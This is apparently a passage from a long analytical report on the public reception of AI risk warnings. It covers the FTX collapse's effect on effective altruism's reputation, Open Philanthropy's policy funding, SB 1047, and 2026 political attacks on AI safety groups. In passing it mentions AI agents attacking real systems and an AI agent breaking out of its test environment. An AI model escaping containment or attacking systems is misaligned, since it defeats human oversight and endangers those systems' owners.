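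Most of these signatories have no special knowledge of Anthropic. A Fields Medal doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a company has lowered its safety standards, and Hart's work in economics is only slightly more relevant. Readers can check the February policy change and the lobbying record without trusting anyone, so the signatures matter more for drawing attention than for persuading readers. They did draw attention, with about 430 people signing by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

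The range of signatories is more informative than their prizes. Émile Torres, one of the two critics who coined the TESCREAL acronym, signed alongside Soares. So did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Because these people don't take their opinions from one another, their agreement is harder to dismiss as repetition.

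But the signatories may not agree on very much. They accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as a complaint about too much regulation and a safety campaigner as a complaint about too little. Some of them also have commercial interests. Verdon, Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf all run or helped to found AI businesses, and a competitor's reputation for safety matters to its customers. Hinton and Bengio, who would have known most about the subject, are not among the names displayed.

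Anthropic's public replies that week were general and did not address the pledges it had dropped. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to make AI firms compete on safety and remained true to its vision. At the stock exchange, Amodei promised to pace the development of AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to bend to business or political pressure. NPR's legal experts focused more on who could hold him to that promise. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic's success appoints four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust.

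Other critics have made the same case from different positions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had earlier said that Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She said the company had always cared too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the mistakes chatbots make now, which is nearly the opposite of the criticism from people who fear extinction.

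The statement did not stop the sale. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion and later fell closer to $1 trillion, but investors were selling AI shares generally that month. Finding out whether the statement hurt the company's standing with officials or the researchers it wants to hire would require surveying those groups before and after, and nobody has published such a survey.

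### What sets the cases apart

| | Published | Form | Who spoke | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" | June 2024 | Short open letter | Current and former staff | Freedom for staff to speak |
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | 165-page essay, free online | Dismissed OpenAI researcher | An American lead over China |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Dated scenario, free online | Former OpenAI researcher and four co-authors | Attention to a forecast |
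| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | Book for sale | Two nonprofit authors | An international halt |
| Statement on Anthropic | November 2026 | One paragraph | Nonprofit with eminent outsiders | Rejection of one company's claims |

The insiders asked for things that governments or investors could easily give, while the nonprofit authors asked for a halt. If Aschenbrenner had demanded a global ban and Yudkowsky had recommended beating China, their receptions might have been reversed. The outcomes also cannot be compared on a single scale, since they include a fund's size, a vice president's remark, a place on a bestseller list and a count of signatures.

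Timing favoured the later works, because many more people had used AI by April 2025 than by June 2024, and by November 2026 AI agents had attacked real systems. The cases are also not independent, since Kokotajlo both signed the letter and led *AI 2027*, and Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter.

Kokotajlo's career offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. He published his 2021 forecast on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and hardly anyone outside that circle noticed. His 2025 forecast reached the vice president. Some of the difference must be due to his new standing as a former OpenAI researcher who had put his equity at risk. But by then he also had a professional writer and a staff, the public knew about ChatGPT, and his earlier forecast had started to come true.

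## Polls before and after the FTX collapse

Kokotajlo's standing rose over several years, during which AI itself changed a great deal, whereas effective altruism's reputation came under threat within about ten days in November 2022, because of a fraud that had nothing to do with AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's most famous supporter and said he earned money to give it away. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), his new charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, planned to spend at least $100 million that year and listed the safe development of AI first among its interests. By that summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million and 61 for effective altruism worth $34 million.

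FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that the company did not have the money. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The FTX collapse can serve as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers suddenly change one thing. Bankman-Fried's fraud was not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, so if people stopped listening to AI risk analyses because of it, that would be an association penalty like the one Hussinger and Pellens measured among the coauthors of scientists guilty of misconduct. But the experiment is messy because other things changed too. AI safety groups lost money, so a group that published less in 2023 may just have had less to spend.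 OpenAI also released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, which drew far more attention to AI than the movement ever had.

### The money and the claims to recover it

The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to reclaim gifts the company made shortly before it failed, to repay its creditors. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the court-appointed examiner as saying that the estate recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. The estate's lawyers began with the largest donations and decided the smallest were not worth pursuing.

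The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and by 2024 it had returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC had spent little of the money and had other donors, and acknowledged that the question was harder for groups without those advantages. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX funds. Effective Ventures US, the legal home of several of the movement's main organisations, moved to settle for $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *Habryka's quick takes*.

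Lightcone Infrastructure, the group Habryka runs and the one behind the forum LessWrong, fared much worse. It had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before the collapse, and the FTX estate sued. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's account that it returned about half of the money, spent another 15% of the total on legal fees, and lost most of a year of its director's energy to the case.

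The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, had received at least $6.5 million from FTX. In October 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a court for a subpoena to find out more about the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). In its filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the estate complained that the centre had refused to account for the money voluntarily.

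*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. AI safety groups therefore had to set money aside or pay lawyers for two years because of FTX. They would have had these costs even if no reader had thought less of their work.

### How many Americans had heard of the movement

A scandal can damage a movement's public image only if people have heard of both. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the effective altruism movement, polled Americans about this before and after the collapse. It did not simply trust people who said they had heard of effective altruism, because they may wrongly think they recognise a phrase made of familiar words. In 2025, 8% of respondents claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the pollsters had made up.

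People who said they understood effective altruism had to explain it. They passed a loose check if their explanation touched on some of its main ideas, and a strict check if it clearly referred to an idea such as doing as much good as possible, or to a person associated with the movement. Pollsters rejected definitions copied from the internet.

| Rethink Priorities poll | Claimed to have heard of it | Passed the loose check | Passed the strict check |
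|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

In the same month as the second of these polls, just as Bankman-Fried's trial was starting, YouGov (2023) asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with effective altruism, and 22% said they were. One reader who replied to the forum post *YouGov Poll on SBF and EA* found this figure hard to believe, having thought even the much lower estimates from May 2022 too high. The two October polls agree fairly well about how many people would claim to know the movement, but their reported figures differ because only Rethink Priorities checked those claims.

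The collapse evidently did not make effective altruism widely known. Under the strict check, a respondent who mentioned Bankman-Fried counted as aware, so awareness should have risen if millions of people had learned of the movement from the scandal. It is less certain that awareness fell. So few people passed the check that small differences in sampling or in how pollsters judged explanations could have produced the apparent drop, and Rethink Priorities considered the 2022 and 2023 results roughly in line.

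The people behind the AI risk argument were equally obscure. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 poll, Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, were each known to 1–2% of respondents, about the same as a fictitious person. Bankman-Fried was known to 20% and Sam Altman to 18%.

### Attitudes among people who knew it

YouGov also gave its respondents a one-sentence definition of effective altruism, which described it as using evidence to do the most good. Two-thirds approved of it, as did 81% of those who said they already knew it, although the same survey had asked them about a fraud trial. Many of those people probably did not know the movement, so they were mostly approving of the definition.

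The better evidence comes from respondents who passed a check that they knew of effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) compiles surveys from the first months after the collapse. About 99% of the Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and attitudes among them stayed positive or possibly improved. Those who also knew about FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower, which is a very large difference. However, so few people knew of both that the estimate is highly uncertain.

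The gap was still there in 2025. Of the people who knew of effective altruism, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not.

This does not reliably measure the damage, because people who knew about FTX may have differed from those who didn't in other ways. People who follow business news are more likely to know the company, and they may also be more sceptical of a philanthropic movement popular in Silicon Valley. Others may have heard of effective altruism only because of the fraud, so the collapse could not have lowered their opinion of it. A proper measurement would have required polling the same people before and after November 2022. The comparison also involves few people, since even the 2025 poll of about 5,600 adults probably included only about 50 to 110 who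 passed either check.

The public seems to be forgetting the scandal. The share who recognised FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025.

### Students

The effective altruism movement has recruited heavily at universities, so students' opinions matter to it more than the public's. Rethink Priorities surveyed university students from November 2022 to February 2023, while the scandal was in the news, and asked what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Most had never come across it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

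The surveyors first reported a higher figure of 18 students, or 7.7%, but five of these turned out not to have encountered effective altruism before. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 3% and 9%.

One reader objected that neither question would identify most of the students whose opinion had dropped. Someone who joined a campus group in 2021 and left in disgust in 2022 would truthfully answer that they had first heard of the movement from a friend. The reader suggested asking people directly whether they had any concerns about effective altruism and, if so, what they were. The objection is strong, because the survey shows that few students knew the movement through FTX but doesn't show how many held FTX against it.

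The student groups' organisers were not very worried about their reputation on campus either. When the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these groups, asked them in May 2023 how worried they were, the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

### Inside the movement

Effective altruists reacted far more strongly than outsiders. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism added questions about FTX to the movement's annual survey. The 1,312 people who answered them rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a 10-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November.

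The half-point drop matters because members who stay in a community long enough to fill in its survey rarely give it a score of 3. The pollsters found that, of 951 people who gave ratings for both dates, 43% had become less satisfied, mostly by a single point, and 4% had become more satisfied.

People's memories of their satisfaction are unreliable, however. A year later, the respondents whom the surveyors could trace recalled feeling about half a point worse after the collapse than they had said at the time, a gap as large as the original drop. They may have been thinking of a later, gloomier month. But the decline also appears in ratings people gave at the time. The main survey opened before the scandal broke, and ratings fell afterwards among both the most and the least involved respondents.

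The respondents blamed the people in charge more than the ideas.

| Effect of the FTX crisis | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Gave them concerns about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| Gave them concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| Gave them concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| Made them less likely to associate with the movement publicly | 38% |
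| Cost the movement's public figures or leaders a substantial amount of their trust | 31% |
| Gave them concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |

Respondents who prioritized AI and other long-term risks were less concerned than those who prioritized global poverty, and less inclined to want a very different community. This may be surprising, since Bankman-Fried's fund had supported long-term causes. Perhaps those focused on long-term risks thought extinction mattered too much for a scandal to change their plans, or perhaps the scandal confirmed doubts that supporters of poverty relief already had about the movement's direction.

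Satisfaction later recovered. The average in *EA Survey 2022*, which combined answers from before and after the collapse, was 7.16. It was 6.77 in a smaller follow-up survey a year after the collapse, but 7.11 in the full 2024 survey, slightly below the 7.26 of 2020. These averages leave out people who had quit effective altruism, so they could substantially understate disillusionment.

People's behaviour changed more than their survey answers. New pledges to give away a tenth of one's income through Giving What We Can, one of the oldest effective altruism organisations, fell by about 70% in 2023. The effective altruism newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. Some of this could be due to the end of FTX's funding for recruitment, since a newsletter also shrinks when too few new subscribers replace those who would have left anyway.

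### AI risk warnings after the collapse

Warnings about AI risk reached their widest audience up to that time in 2023, which suggests that the FTX scandal had not discredited them along with effective altruism. In March, less than five months after the bankruptcy, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky, although his ideas had circulated among effective altruists for years. In May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement organised by a group that had received millions of dollars from FTX. The president of the European Commission read the statement out in September.

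Many of those who signed or quoted the statement may not have known about the money, since the subpoena request did not make the news until that October, so their support is weak evidence that the link did not bother people. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 statement on Anthropic is a better test, because the link had been public for three years by then and eminent people still signed. But the centre had kept itself in the background, and the signatories may have paid more attention to each other's names than to the organiser's.

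Anthropic also fits poorly with the theory that FTX's money damaged the reputation of whatever it funded. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and four years later investors bought a record quantity of its shares.

Interest in AI risk also seems to have become less tied to the effective altruism label. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka writes that activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023, largely because of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's articles. He thinks the collapse of FTX reduced traffic to nearly everything close to effective altruism, but affected LessWrong much less than the movement's own forum. In the Netherlands, completions of introductory effective altruism courses at universities fell from about 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, and organisers reported far less interest in these courses but a lot of interest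 in AI safety ones.

This rules out a penalty large enough to end discussion of the subject, but not a modest one. A loss as small as the 8–9% that Hussinger and Pellens measured would not have been visible in 2023, when mentions of AI in the world's legislatures rose by about three-quarters. The scandal may also have influenced who spoke for the cause. Hinton and Bengio, the most prominent voices that year, came from universities and Google, not from the movement. Editors already had ample reason to prefer them, but after November 2022 having no link to Bankman-Fried was a further advantage.

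### Who kept their distance

There are few documented cases of people avoiding an AI safety group because of FTX, and no official or journalist appears to have said publicly that they did so. The compilation of early surveys mentions second-hand claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked", and describes them as plausible. One of its writers guessed that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much their colleagues care about the movement's troubles.

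The evidence about donors is slightly clearer. Fundraisers for the movement's central organisations said that a couple of significant donors became more cautious about paying for movement-building because of FTX, a few others gave more to fill the gap, and most did not change. One of the organisations reported more interest from donors. The compilers' best guess was that fundraising for specific causes, which would include AI safety, had hardly suffered.

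The most concrete case of a partner withdrawing comes from Lightcone, which reported in late 2024 that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. It added that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs" for Moskovitz. In the passage Pollock quotes, Lightcone lists the end of FTX's funding as a separate setback and does not link it to this caution. Open Philanthropy described a broader withdrawal by Good Ventures from a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and said it expected to give more overall. By then, Moskovitz also faced many other controversies.

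If FTX did play a part, the penalty came from inside the funder network. A donor publicly associated with a discredited donor's movement has more to lose from another scandal than an outsider does, and so has more reason to be careful.

### Dropping the name

In the follow-up survey of December 2023, 31% of 398 respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and 6% had stopped permanently. The survey was small and recruited people still on the movement's mailing lists and forum, so it probably missed those who had cut all ties.

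When the surveyors asked people why they were dissatisfied, 13% of those who gave reasons cited FTX as a very important one. Others mentioned the movement's focus on AI, its lack of diversity, or the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, when a board that included people with ties to effective altruism briefly removed Altman.

Nobody appears to have counted how many organisations dropped the effective altruism label. Many AI safety groups had never used it. Those that had could quietly remove it from their websites, leaving little trace, and had no reason to announce that they were embarrassed. Katja Grace joked about denouncing the movement when she defended her survey of AI researchers, which suggests there was pressure to disown it.

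The habit of dropping the name also makes an association penalty harder to measure. If the people most worried about their reputations stop mentioning the movement, outsiders will have fewer links to hold against them. A survey could then find little damage partly because these people had avoided it.

### The audiences that polls miss

National polls are a poor way to measure how opinion changed among the few people who decide whether to take a warning seriously. If 2,000 officials, congressional staff and journalists handled most of what Washington hears about AI risk, they would make up about one in 130,000 American adults, and a poll of 5,600 people would have only a 4% chance of including one of them. All 2,000 could have stopped returning AI safety groups' calls in November 2022 without changing any figure that Rethink Priorities reported.

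Such people are also much more likely than the public to know about both FTX and effective altruism. The low ratings from respondents who knew of both may therefore be a better guide to opinion in Washington than the public's more favorable average. For the same reason, one commenter in 2023 asked for surveys of machine learning researchers, academics and technology workers in San Francisco. A member of the team that compiled the polls agreed that this would be useful but knew of no plans for it.

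The timing of the polls is also a limitation. Most date from the year after the collapse, when few Americans had reason to care who had paid for AI research. That changed once governments began to consider rules that could cost companies money. Opponents of those rules have since made a point of mentioning that FTX paid for AI safety research, so voters who have forgotten FTX, or never knew of the connection, can still learn of it from them.

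## Funding investigations and the political campaign against effective altruism

In October 2023, during Bankman-Fried's trial, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million to pay a first group of technology fellows. They worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created that year. The arrangement is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people they place in government. Other organisations, such as TechCongress, run similar programmes.

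### What Politico documented and what its critics inferred

By the time of the article, Horizon had more than a dozen active AI fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, one of the two senators who had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

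Politico also reported the foundation's ties to companies that new rules would affect. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and a foundation staff member sat on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was a former roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive.

Critics' conclusions went further than these facts. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the foundation's experts would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". But a foundation paid the fellows' salaries, and most of the offices that answered Politico said that the senator or senior staff made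 the decisions. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law.

The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic shares would go to his philanthropy. If he does this, Anthropic's success will not make him richer, but his foundation will have more to give away, including to groups that warn about AI.

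Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found an August 2022 planning document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

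Neither man would say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The article's evidence supports this complaint about disclosure better than any of its others, and officials could have addressed it without deciding whether AI was dangerous.

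Two years later, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, supplied some of the missing figures. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money for wealthy donors. By then, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

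The Washington Examiner suspected that Horizon fellows had influenced export controls on advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists favour. Horizon's profiles mention two fellows who worked on the subject. A third worked for Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for such chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Many Republicans independently want to keep chips from China, so the bill is weak evidence of the fellow's influence. Some Horizon fellows had also published essays arguing against apocalyptic views of AI.

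### RAND and Biden's executive order

In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has long advised the American government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. Matheny was prominent among effective altruists and later joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

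In April 2023 a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed several people in another donor's network a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the draft was not final and that no funder could influence its findings.

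That October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. On 30 October, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models.

Matheny's remark is better evidence of influence than any of Horizon's placements, because he was in a position to know what RAND had sent to the White House. But chief executives tend to overstate how much their organization's work has mattered when they address their own staff, and "informed" could mean anything from drafting a passage to supplying background reading. The order did not include the licensing that Alstott had proposed.

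The effect of Open Philanthropy's money is even harder to determine. Matheny had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and Alstott had worked there too, so officials would probably have listened to them without the grants. The grants may have paid for research that gave them more to tell officials. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

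### SB 1047 and the sponsors' money

California's SB 1047 had both famous supporters and a much-criticised sponsor. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, Andrew Ng, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

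The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's official sponsors, which in California are groups that help to write a bill and campaign for it. Opponents pointed to the centre's funding, which included $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy as well as the FTX money. They also noted that its director, Dan Hendrycks, had helped to found a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the law. Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

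Some of the opposition relied on false claims that did not concern money or motives. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch article from October 2025, mentions rumours that the bill would send start-up founders to jail.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did as much harm. He also thought it should have distinguished between risky and harmless uses. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention effective altruism or the sponsors' donors.

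The governor's veto message did not criticize the bill's sponsors, but he would have had little reason to do so even if he disliked them. Better evidence came in September 2025, when he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, sponsored both bills, while the Center for AI Safety sponsored only the first. The text changed much more than the people behind it, which suggests that the text was the main obstacle in 2024, along with pressure from large companies and from Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi.

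Hinton and Bengio's support did not prevent Newsom from vetoing SB 1047, partly because other eminent scientists opposed the bill. On the day of the veto, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed it, would help the state develop an alternative.

### From donors to ideology

By 2025, AI companies were themselves questioning who funded their critics. OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. In a post quoted by TechCrunch, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI sent the subpoenas because several of the groups had opposed the restructuring after Elon Musk sued the company over it, which "raised questions of transparency about who was funding them" and whether they were coordinating.

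Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about its links to him. But TechCrunch, citing NBC News, reported that OpenAI also asked Encode and six other groups for their communications about Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI asked Encode about its support for SB 53 as well, though that bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure.

In the same week, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of positioning itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". The critics in Politico's reporting had worried that the safety network was too close to the AI companies and would protect them from regulation. Sacks made almost the opposite complaint, that an AI company and its allies were pushing rules on an industry that did not want them.

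Not all Republicans followed him. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Two objections reported in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* had nothing to do with effective altruism. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she objected to the ban because it would have undone a law her state had just passed to protect children. A leading figure in Trump's movement told Woolf that the AI industry's work was among "the most blasphemous endeavors".

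### The resignation and the attacks of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew over 100 million views, was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in full in Hopkins (2026), *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important members of staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment research.

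Amodei, Altman and Musk then called for slower development. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, estimated that AI had become more important to the public in one week than in the whole previous year.

The administration responded within a week. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "The whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that an old and "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind the calls for AI safety. Sacks described organisations linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The White House reposted the slogan.

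Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has also accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". This accusation fits the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models better than it fits a reply to Coxon.

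Coxon had accused two companies of recklessness, based on what he had seen while working for them. Calling the whole subject an ideology did not address his accusations. He had given up a fortune and his former colleagues agreed with him, so he was difficult to dismiss as a salesman or someone with a grudge, and a movement with unpopular ideas was easier to attack.

### The memo

Later that month a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy and reported that one of Trump's political advisers, who does not work for the White House, had written it. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also called Dario and Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's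 foundation "The Anthropic knot" and mentioned Bankman-Fried.

Some of the criticism is accurate and relevant. Karnofsky ran the largest funder of AI safety, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for Anthropic. Readers should know this before they treat the same warning from Anthropic and from the foundation's grantees as independent. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists, but AFP describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days. Politico had reported most of these ties in 2023.

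Much of the rest of the criticism has no bearing on AI. Someone with eccentric views about shrimp can still be right that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. Curi and Caputo note that the memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without tying them directly to Amodei. The charge about foreigners has some basis. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI, but this makes it harder to present the movement as chiefly an AI campaign.

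Conservative media and campaign groups made similar charges. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) partly targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It described METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator, which is a fair reason to ask how independent METR is. It also criticised METR's chief executive for having advocated open borders, though that is no reason to doubt the tests.

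### Critics on the left

The movement also has opponents who dislike Trump. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth and the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

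Critics on the left and the right agree that the movement is powerful and out of touch, but they disagree about whose interests it serves. Gyauch-Lewis thinks it serves technology billionaires, and Trump's allies think it is holding their companies back. These two motives can hardly both be the main explanation for the same warnings. The donor's interest in an AI company deserves the same scrutiny as Moskovitz's.

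### Who spread the attacks

Johnston analyzed more than 10,000 posts and found that hostility rose after the resignation. He also tried to identify who was behind it, and found dozens of accounts, including those of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and two political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He argued that people who accused safety groups of running a paid influence campaign were often taking part in one themselves.

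His data show that many of the loudest accounts had a financial or political interest, but not how much of the hostility those accounts caused. He also found heavy posting by people with no known links to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few commentators on the left who see the fears as industry hype. The attacks on METR may have been a response to an essay by Amodei that came out around the same time as Coxon's post.

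Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November 2026, provides firmer evidence of payment. Dowdell followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. More than 80 influencers had posted such links in at least two dozen campaigns about AI, including attacks on "AI doomers". Only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of AI.

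Almost none of the posts disclosed that someone had paid for them. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The links strongly suggest that Urban Legend, which declined to comment, was involved, but they do not identify the client for most of the campaigns. Most of Urban Legend's work is unrelated to AI.

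### One standard for both sides

The funding of articles about the attacks matters as well as the funding of the attacks themselves. Johnston and Dowdell write for a project of the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and was among the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. Much of the best reporting on the industry's political money comes from Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Crozier (2026) investigated this kind of funding in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

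The funding does not make the reporting wrong. Anyone can check an election filing or follow a link, just as they can check the grants that Politico listed. But the funding should affect how far readers trust judgements they cannot check, such as which stories an outlet chose not to pursue.

The two sides' 2026 election spending is the easiest to compare because super PACs, a type of political committee, have to report what they spend. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives a total for the safety side, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives figures for the industry's largest group. The numbers are from mid-October.

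| | Raised or promised | Spent on the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups and individual donors together | No total available | $48 million |
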